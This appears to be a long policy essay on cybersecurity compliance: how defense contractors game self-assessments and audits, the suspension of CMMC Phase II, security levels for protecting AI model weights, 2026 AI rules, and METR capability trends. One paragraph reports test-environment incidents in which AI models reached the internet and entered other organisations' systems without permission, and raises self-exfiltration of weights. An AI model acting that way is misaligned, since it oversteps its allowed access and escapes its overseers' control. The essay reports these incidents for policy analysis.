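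An audit of defense contractors found serious security gaps. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked for the audit. The inspector general selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts suitable for the audit, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). The auditors found that contractors used multifactor authentication and strong passwords inconsistently and left network vulnerabilities unfixed, according to JD Supra's *Vulnerable Systems*. MeriTalk reported that the Defense Department also had no process for verifying that contractors complied.

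In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the standard. If they had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 74% of such contractors violated it. But missing one of 110 requirements counts as a violation, so the result doesn't show how weak their defences were.

The department was slow to act on these findings. By October 2023 some of the inspector general's recommendations had been open for more than 1,500 days, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023). They included requiring contractors to use strong passwords and lock computers after three failed logins.

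Suppliers also file a score for themselves. It starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most missing requirements, so it can fall as low as −203. In a 2026 survey of 302 contractors, the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk. Over the same year, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. (CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the survey.)

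An average of 51 means that, by their own account, suppliers are missing the equivalent of about 12 of the most heavily weighted requirements more than eight years after the deadline. The fall in confidence could be a good sign if the prospect of an outside assessment made suppliers examine their scores more carefully. It could also mean that some suppliers raised their scores without doing the work.

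### Six ways to be certified and insecure

Compliance and security can come apart in several ways, and each tends to leave traces.

| What goes wrong | A sign of it |
|---|---|
| The assessment covers only part of the network | Payroll and purchasing records list people and machines that the assessed inventory lacks |
| The defences were in place only on the day | Scans, log reviews and account clean-ups bunch in the weeks before the assessment |
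| The company made the evidence for the auditor | Policies repeat the standard's wording, and the staff who supposedly follow them can't describe them |
| The company pays its own auditor | An assessor almost never fails anyone, or firms that fail with one assessor soon pass with another |
| The controls no longer match the attacks | Attackers keep getting into certified firms by routes that no requirement covers |
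| The company lied | Its score collapses when an outsider recalculates it |

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits assessors for the Defense Department, had to meet NIST SP 800-171 itself. It told the department that it had run some exercises only to satisfy the assessors, such as risk assessments worded to include the keywords they would look for. It also found its self-assessments less rigorous than the outside ones that followed. The staff responsible for security often carry out the self-assessment, so each gap they report can look like their own failure.

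The Cyber AB depends on demand for outside assessments, so its criticism of self-assessment is unsurprising. Its complaint about paperwork is more persuasive because there the Cyber AB is criticizing the system it runs.

It had also put its sensitive government data in a separate cloud environment. This is a sensible way to limit how many systems need expensive protection, provided the data stays there. If an engineer emails a drawing from an ordinary account, the drawing is on a system no assessor has examined.

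The Defense Department's third-party certificates last three years, but a company that makes a significant change to its certified network must pay for another complete assessment. A firm that wants to replace an old server or install a better security tool therefore has a reason to wait. The Cyber AB suggests assessing only what has changed, which would remove most of that reason.

Companies also choose and pay their assessors, as online shops did in the experiment where six scanning firms certified a flawed site. The Defense Department's inspector general recommended that The Cyber AB check whether assessors listed by previously authorised assessment firms actually worked for those firms.

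An auditor can also fake an audit. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. That case involved financial accounts, but a buyer could check for similar copying in security reports by looking for identical passages across several reports from the same assessor.

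### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The Defense Department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check that suppliers met requirements already in their contracts. After complaints about cost and complexity it simplified the programme, and the final rule came out in October 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). CMMC has three levels:

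- **Level 1** covers routine contract information. Suppliers assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements.
- **Level 2** covers the sensitive information described above and all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Some suppliers may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information were to need an outside assessment every three years.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical information. It adds 24 requirements, and government staff carry out the assessment.

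Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of many new contracts from 10 November 2026. Level 3 assessments were to follow a year later, with full coverage in November 2028. Even on the original schedule, most suppliers would have had nearly nine years after the 2017 deadline before they needed an outside check.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense suspended CMMC Phase II. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs and "severe shortages" of assessors, MeriTalk reported. The department also told contracting officers to remove outside-assessment requirements from current solicitations and existing contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). Self-assessments and some government-led checks continue, according to DoD CIO.

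Assessors had spare capacity in early 2026. In February they completed 125 certifications but could have completed 1,496, according to ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*. ISI, which sells compliance services, concludes that few suppliers were ready. Another likely reason for the low number is that most suppliers didn't yet need a certificate.

A shortage could still have followed once certificates became compulsory. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2, according to ExecutiveGov, and about 2,000 had obtained certificates by August. Certifying the other 78,000 would take 52 years at February's pace and a little over four at full capacity. Phase II would not have required them all to be certified at once, because it applied contract by contract. The number of certified assessors had also grown from 633 in late 2025 to more than 1,100.

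Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* describes the programme as ahead of schedule, because the department had not expected 2,600 certificates until the end of 2027. Yet 2,600 is only about 3% of the suppliers that need Level 2. (Summit 7 also sells CMMC services.)

The department's argument about cost is weaker than it looks. According to CSIS, the department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on a first outside assessment, including $31,000 for the assessor. The rest is mostly the company's own time and preparation. The Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach $594,000 if a supplier also had to buy the defences it lacked. The assessor's fee is about 5% of that upper figure.

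Suspending Phase II saves suppliers the assessment fee and some preparation, but they must still install the defences. A supplier that cannot afford those defences probably never met the requirements it had agreed to. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises reporting on 997 responses to the department's consultation, lists assessment fees as one complaint among several. Suppliers also often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protection.

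More than half of respondents supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies wants a programme that relies less on assessments made at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps in late October, including clearer guidance for assessors and a possible narrower restart of Phase II. By 30 October the department had set no new date.

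The Cyber AB proposes that the government or large contractors provide a secure environment where small suppliers can do their sensitive work. This looks like the most promising way to cut the cost, because assessors could examine one environment thoroughly instead of thousands of small networks. Each supplier would still have to keep the data inside that environment.

### When following the standard isn't enough

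An honest company can pass a competent assessment and still have serious weaknesses if the standard overlooks them. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) examined what problems would remain if an organisation followed each of three US standards, covering federal tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, literally as a checklist.

A study of security standards found 148 problems of varying severity. Experts at organisations that use the standards reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 in their own systems, thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. Nobody outside the research team assessed the other 99. The study shows that an organisation can comply fully and still have security problems, though it doesn't measure how often attackers exploit them. It also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, so the same flaw can persist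 at every organisation that follows it.

Organisations can also keep following old advice after the evidence no longer supports it. Since 2017, NIST has advised organisations not to make people change passwords on a fixed schedule, because people tend to pick predictable variations, such as "Summer25" followed by "Autumn25". Yet Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues checked 135 US and Canadian institutions and found that outdated password expiry rules were still prevalent, although MFA was widespread (*Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, 2024). An auditor with an old checklist could mark down a university for following the newer advice.

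CMMC has a similar problem. It tests suppliers against Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST published Revision 3 in 2024. The task force has suggested moving to Revision 3.

Certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, rest on an assumption about attackers. Evaluators may accept a known flaw if they judge that exploiting it would take more time and expertise than an attacker at the certified level has. Sistany points out that AI reduces the need for both, but schemes revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks get easier. Sistany suggests recording the assumed cost of an attacker's time so that someone can later check whether the assumption still holds.

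*COMMAND* (2022) argues more broadly that Common Criteria and similar standards turn into paperwork and probably divert resources from security. That may be true of heavily documented standards, but it is a poor argument against checking in general, because some checks, such as testing whether a password alone opens an account, need very little paperwork.

### Penalties for false statements

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who reveals the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This gives insiders, who can often see problems that an outside scan would miss, a strong reason to come forward.

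Two defence cases from 2025 illustrate such a lie. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* gives the amounts, and the Justice Department described the conduct in its settlement announcements.

MORSE Corp, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million after reporting a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

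Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which contracts for the university's research, paid $875,000 to settle Justice Department allegations, without admitting liability. The department alleged that a laboratory had not run antivirus software on its systems, and that the reported score of 98 was for a fictitious environment, not for any system that handled the sensitive data.

In both cases the false statement was enough to create liability, even without a breach. The government can therefore act before anyone is harmed, whereas an ordinary negligence claim requires harm.

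The threat may still be too weak for a firm that faces large costs. If doing the work would cost $594,000 and a lie would lead to a $4.6 million settlement, lying is cheaper whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 13%. For an $875,000 settlement, the threshold is 68%. (This ignores legal fees, lost contracts and the consciences of the people who sign.)

Enforcement also appeared to slow in 2026. Summit 7 found no new cybersecurity settlements by mid-year, despite industry talk of more than 100 pending cases, and suspected that staff cuts at the Justice Department were the reason. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, by the lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026), argues that the suspension of Phase II exposes suppliers to more legal risk because the government will scrutinise their own statements more closely. Closer scrutiny depends on whether the government has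 the staff for it.

The government has also retreated from checking software makers' statements. A 2022 OMB memorandum required agencies to have their software suppliers sign a statement that the suppliers followed secure development practices. CISA published the form in March 2024, and agencies had to collect statements for critical software by June and for other software by September.

President Biden's January 2025 order would have made suppliers send evidence for their signed statements, with CISA checking a sample and the White House publishing the results. The Trump administration dropped that plan and later stopped requiring the form, though agencies may still ask for it. By then, no one had systematically checked whether the signed statements were true.

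### A duty to fix what a company knows about

A regulator could require a software maker to fix, or at least report, every serious flaw it finds. Sistany warns that without an independent record of those findings, such a rule is "a tax on looking", because a maker can reduce its obligations by searching less or recording less. The regulator then sees fewer reported flaws and can't tell whether the software has improved.

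Suppose a program has 1,200 serious flaws and its maker must report the share of known flaws it fixed before release.

| Invented figures | Thorough search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 1,000 | 500 |
| Flaws fixed | 600 | 450 |
| Share of known flaws fixed | 60% | 90% |
| Flaws left in the program | 600 | 750 |

A narrower scan gives the maker a better score even though it results in a worse program. Sistany would partly fix this by requiring the maker to publish what it scanned and how, alongside the percentage. A buyer could then see if the maker had stopped using a scanner or excluded part of the program.

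CISA's three-day patch rule handles this better, because an agency's deadline can start from its own entry on the central dashboard. Scan results already reached that dashboard automatically under BOD 23-01, and agencies that can't send them that way must file reports by hand every two weeks. If an agency stops scanning, CISA can see the gap in the data. Sistany thinks it mattered that CISA had the record before attaching a duty to it.

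Agencies still run the scanning tools themselves and could hide a flaw from an automatic feed, but that would take deliberate effort, unlike leaving it out of a written report.

Sistany suggests several ways to create a similar feed from software makers, such as giving an auditor access to a maker's records or making that access a condition of a government contract. Makers can fairly object that a list of their unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker who stole it. Having an auditor inspect the list on the maker's premises would be less risky than keeping a central copy.

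Sistany also says the argument would be wrong if a regulator imposed such a duty without an independent record and companies kept finding as many flaws as before.

### Choosing a method of checking

| Method | Cost | Delay | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Low; from about $4,000 for a basic defence self-assessment | Days or weeks, often repeated yearly | Overstate its own score |
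| Independent assessment | About $102,000 for a small defence supplier | Months, often repeated every one to three years | Narrow the scope, prepare for the day or pick a lenient assessor |
| Outside scanning | Low for each organisation | Hours or days | Block the scanner, or fix only what it can see |
| Automatic reporting | High to set up, lower afterwards | Up to about three days for federal agencies | Leave machines out of the inventory |

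Automatic reporting is the hardest method to fake for controls that software can detect, such as patches, EDR and enforced MFA. It suits large organisations, and small ones on a shared platform that can report for them. Outside scanning is the quickest to start because it needs nothing installed. Log reviews and backups need a human assessor, preferably one whom the company didn't choose and who arrives with little notice.

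Attestation is still worth having alongside the other methods. It makes a named person responsible, and a false answer can support a False Claims Act case. It also gives inspectors a claim to test.

The methods work better together because the government can use the cheap ones to decide where to use the expensive ones. Suppose 8,000 of 80,000 suppliers badly overstate their scores, and the government can inspect 800 suppliers a year. Random inspections would catch about 80 of them. Now suppose outside scans flag 4,000 suppliers whose visible systems don't fit their scores, and half of those are among the 8,000. Inspecting 800 of the flagged suppliers would catch about 400. The government should still choose some inspections at random, so that suppliers whose visible systems look good can't count on avoiding inspection. Random inspections would also provide an unbiased estimate of how inflated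 the scores are across all suppliers.

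## Applying the same pressures to AI developers

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Only a handful of companies hold the most capable models, so a rule that binds those companies covers most of the risk, whereas the payment card standard has to reach millions of shops.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per 750 words, approximately. The owner also cannot undo a theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently.

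A model might also escape on its own. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar testing incidents. It would be much more serious if a model copied its own weights to an outside server.

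Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their weights, but Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't be enough. As with the hospitals and utilities in the first section, much of the harm from a break-in would fall on other people.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

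| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | MFA, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; hardware keys for sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | FedRAMP High; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
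| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, an intruder with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit would barely inconvenience legitimate users, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously hamper them.

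The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

### What developers report

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, according to Anthropic (2026). The security part requires that weights be "highly protected" against non-state attackers, which is close to RAND's SL3. But Anthropic's standard left out insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights, while RAND's SL3 is partly about insiders.

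Google DeepMind's framework bases its security targets on what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon and SL4 for models that can automate AI research, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The framework follows RAND's goals and principles rather than its list of measures, so an outsider can't use that list to check whether the company has met a target.

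*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that companies don't publicly state which of RAND's levels they meet. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a precise account of the gaps would help attackers. But without a baseline, outsiders can't tell whether a new rule has changed anything.

Reaching SL5, the top security level, will take years of building. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their draft covers shielded buildings, isolated networks and new security features in AI chips. Developers have to raise those features with chip makers while the chips are still being designed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

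An order to reach SL5 within six months would therefore fail today, however large the fine, but the government could successfully order developers to start work on the buildings and chips, particularly if it also offered to vet staff. The federal logging rule failed partly because its deadlines ignored how long agencies needed to get funding, and a rule on AI security could easily set deadlines that ignore how long construction takes.

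### The rules in December 2026

| Lever | Who is bound | Date | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor each company hires, and its own board | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that choose to take part | Up to 30 days before a model's release | National security agencies | None in the order |
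| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
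| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

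The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

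Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, so most of the companies will probably meet the first deadline, but that will be little evidence of how secure they are. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in payment card scans.

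Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Scope matters because the accord's controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, so they address the escape of models more than the theft of their weights. A company could apparently satisfy them while leaving its weights poorly protected from spies.

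The June 2026 order invites developers to give national security agencies early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, so that the agencies can prepare. It gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. Developers will certainly take the threat of a forced withdrawal seriously, but they can't prepare for it well without knowing what would trigger it.

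The European rules come closest to a security requirement. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories must set a security goal that includes protection against at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is roughly equivalent to SL3. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

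California and New York rely on public disclosure. A large developer in California must publish a framework that includes how it secures unreleased model weights, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. The state sets no minimum level of security, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. California's fines are also small. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million under the EU Act, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

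The laws also differ on whether a developer has to report a theft. Under the EU code, a signatory has five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which someone copies the weights or the model copies itself. In California, a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so that clause would not require a developer to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service if no one had been hurt.

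These rules arrived fairly quickly, partly because legislators could copy from the safety frameworks that companies had been publishing since 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes those frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Voluntary commitments can therefore speed up rule-making even if they change little by themselves.

### Security levels as a contract condition

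The US government already sets security terms for the AI services it buys. FedRAMP, for example, certifies some of these services, but it mainly protects the government's data. A developer could keep every agency's files safe and still leave its model weights exposed on a research network that no federal customer uses.

In its defence policy law for the 2026 financial year, Congress told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft, tampering and insider threats, and to put the requirements into its contracts.

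RAND's levels would be a natural starting point, because SL3 and SL4 already include standards that federal contracts use, but they would need rewriting before they could go into a contract. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and phrases such as "significant investment in advanced security systems" would be hard to enforce. The SL5 draft is a better model. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls behind FedRAMP, so federal assessors would already know most of the vocabulary.

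A contract condition would have to cover the developer's whole operation, since thieves will look for the least protected copy of the weights. It should also name an assessor whom the developer didn't choose. Defence suppliers' record of grading their own compliance with NIST SP 800-171, which is only one item in SL3, shows that self-assessment is unreliable.

The condition would be weakest against the large AI developers that matter most, because federal sales are a small part of their business and agencies that depend on their models would hesitate to drop them, just as agencies hesitated to drop Microsoft's cloud. The government could make the threat of losing federal business more believable by offering something in return for compliance, such as staff vetting or intelligence about attackers.

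### What insurers can and can't do

Insurers have started to limit their coverage of AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, wrote the clauses.

Some newer insurance policies require a check first. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, insures businesses' AI agents after an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This is similar to how insurers came to require MFA, but better because somebody tests applicants' answers. These policies cover ordinary commercial losses, such as those caused by an agent that leaks a customer's data or invents a refund policy, but not the theft of a frontier model by a foreign state.

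In principle, insurers could do more to improve security at AI developers than at small firms. Because there are so few developers and so much money is at stake, an insurer could afford to send engineers to inspect each one. It could also require new security measures at the next renewal, without waiting for legislation.

The worst losses are far beyond what any insurer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, and a theft would cause $500 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

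| Invented figures, per year | Society | Insurer with a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss with it | $2.5 billion | $5 million |
| Saving | $2.5 billion | $5 million |

The safeguard's benefit to society is more than twelve times its cost, but the insurer saves only a fortieth of that cost, so it has no reason to require the safeguard. Insurers began requiring MFA after a wave of ransomware claims, and they should not wait for claims over stolen frontier models before requiring safeguards against such theft.

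US nuclear liability rules offer a partial model for AI developers. Nuclear operators must buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident causes losses above that amount, all operators pay into a shared second layer of cover, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Congress decides how to handle any losses beyond that. A similar scheme for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers, and developers a reason to complain about careless competitors. The government would still have to set the minimum level of security, because taxpayers would bear the remaining risk.

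### Should the rules be binding?

The developers themselves supply one of the better arguments for binding rules. Isolated networks and strict access limits slow research, so a company that adopts them alone risks falling behind. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL4 on the condition that the whole field adopts it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the safeguards it had planned for its highest levels might be impossible without collective action, and it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. Its new security goals are public targets, not firm commitments.

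Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Resident evaluators could help with security too, because they would see how staff handle model weights day to day, not just during audits.

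*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers to work with companies instead of regulating them, a policy the vice president praised at the accord's launch. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the charge that established companies want rules that they can afford and newcomers can't.

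This argument has some merit. FedRAMP's old route cost small firms about as much as large ones, and SL5 buildings would cost far more. Those who acknowledged helping with the SL5 draft include the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic. They know the subject, but their employers would benefit from a standard that suits their own data centres.

But the objection applies equally to the accord, because six large companies are setting their own standards under it. Legislators can also reduce the burden on newcomers by tying duties to what a model can do, so that a start-up with a modest model is exempt. A start-up with a dangerous model should not be exempt, because a thief would gain as much from stealing its weights as from stealing Google's.

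Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. This is clearly right for basic security, where an assessor can test whether a password alone opens an account with access to weights, or try to copy a large dummy file out of the data centre. It is much harder to test whether a system would withstand a year of attacks by a top intelligence agency, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on what that would take.

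A sensible law would therefore make SL3 compulsory now for any developer whose models pass a set capability threshold, with assessors chosen by the regulator. It would set a later date for SL4 and require developers to begin the slow construction for SL5. To keep newcomers in the market, the government could support a secure data centre that several of them share, much as the Cyber AB proposes for small defence suppliers.

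Even that law would leave a gap, because a rival can gain a lot without copying any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model. A person can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation, so limits on outgoing data won't stop an engineer from taking them to a new job.

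## How much time each lever saves, and whether it is enough

The table shows the time from a rule's announcement until half, and then three quarters, of those it covered had complied. For patching, the count starts when CISA lists a flaw. Many entries are unknown because the issuer didn't publish a starting level of adoption or track how many had complied.

| Lever | Lead time | Time to half | Time to three quarters | Reach | Evidence that it worked |
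|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to patch flaws in the KEV catalogue (BOD 22-01) | None; usually 2–3 weeks per flaw | About a week for critical flaws | Unknown | About 100 federal agencies | Moderate |
| Three-day patch order (BOD 26-04) | 180 days | Unknown | Unknown | About 100 federal agencies | None yet |
| Order to reject forged email (BOD 18-01) | 12 months | Under 12 months | About 12 months or longer | Over 1,000 federal domains | Fairly strong |
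| Order to adopt MFA (EO 14028) | 6 months | Over 12 months | Unknown | About 100 federal agencies | Weak |
| Order to install EDR | 23 months | Unknown | About 23 months | About 100 federal agencies | Weak |
| Order to keep more logs | 24 months | Not reached in 24 months | Not reached | 23 major agencies | Good evidence that it failed |
| FedRAMP's new rules on fixing flaws | 6 months, plus 3 months' grace | Unknown | Unknown | About 660 cloud services | None yet |
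| Cyber Essentials contract rule | Under a year | Unknown | Unknown | Bidders for certain UK contracts | Weak |
| Visa's fines and rewards (largest merchants) | 9 months | 7–10 months | About 12 months | Part of a group of 1,200 merchants | Moderate |
| Shift of counterfeit-card losses | About 4 years | Just under 6 years | About 7½ years | About 4.6 million US storefronts | Moderate |
| GitHub's MFA rule | 10 months | Unknown | Under 23 months | Accounts GitHub selected | Strong |
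| Azure's MFA rule for its web portal | 2 months | Unknown | 7 months, leaving aside extensions | Customers outside the US government cloud | Strong, but no starting level |
| Insurers' MFA condition | Until the next yearly renewal | Unknown | Unknown | Firms that buy cover | Weak |
| New York's first MFA rule | 12 months | Unknown | Unknown | Financial firms the state licenses | Weak |
| Breach disclosure laws | Varies by state | Unknown | Unknown | Firms holding residents' data | Small effect on defences |
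| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 3 years | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly all connected products sold in the EU | None yet |

The fastest rules mostly required a change of settings. An administrator can switch on MFA, but an agency has to buy storage for its logs and a shop has to buy a terminal. The times are therefore a poor guide to which lever is strongest, but they are more useful for planning, because a new rule will probably take about as long as an old one that required similar work.

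These figures also measure how long a lever took, not how much time it saved. In the card standard's first two years, compliance among Visa's largest merchants reached 36%, or about 18 points a year. At that pace, they would have needed another 27 months to reach 77%. With Visa's fines and rewards, they took about 12 months, so the programme may have saved about 15 months, minus any time saved because of the TJX theft. Most of the other levers don't allow even this rough an estimate.

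### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, or their time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer, harder set of tasks.

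METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

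The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Two groups have measured cybersecurity separately. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two later models beat that trend by a wide margin. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months (METR, 2026).

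Dividing a lead time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings. The 180 days of BOD 26-04 are 5.9 months, or about 1.6 doublings at METR's latest rate, which would make the horizon about three times as long (2^1.6 ≈ 3). The table shows how much longer the horizon would be at the end of three different lead times if each rate held throughout.

| Doubling time | 180 days (BOD 26-04) | 12 months | 3 years (Cyber Resilience Act) |
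|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 6 times | 200 times |
| 5.7 months | 2 times | 4 times | 80 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3 times | 35 times |

The choice of growth rate hardly matters for a rule with a short deadline, but over three years it changes the estimated growth in time horizons by a factor of almost 30. The factor of 1,000 for the Cyber Resilience Act is therefore best read as very large growth rather than a precise figure. Two of the Act's three years have already passed, and at METR's latest rate horizons would grow about tenfold in the remaining year. They would grow by about 2% during a three-day patching deadline.

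### Why a thousandfold horizon isn't a thousandfold attacker

A longer horizon means a model can do harder tasks, but the same proportional increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this distortion matters less for today's models.

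The time horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that handling the human task times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

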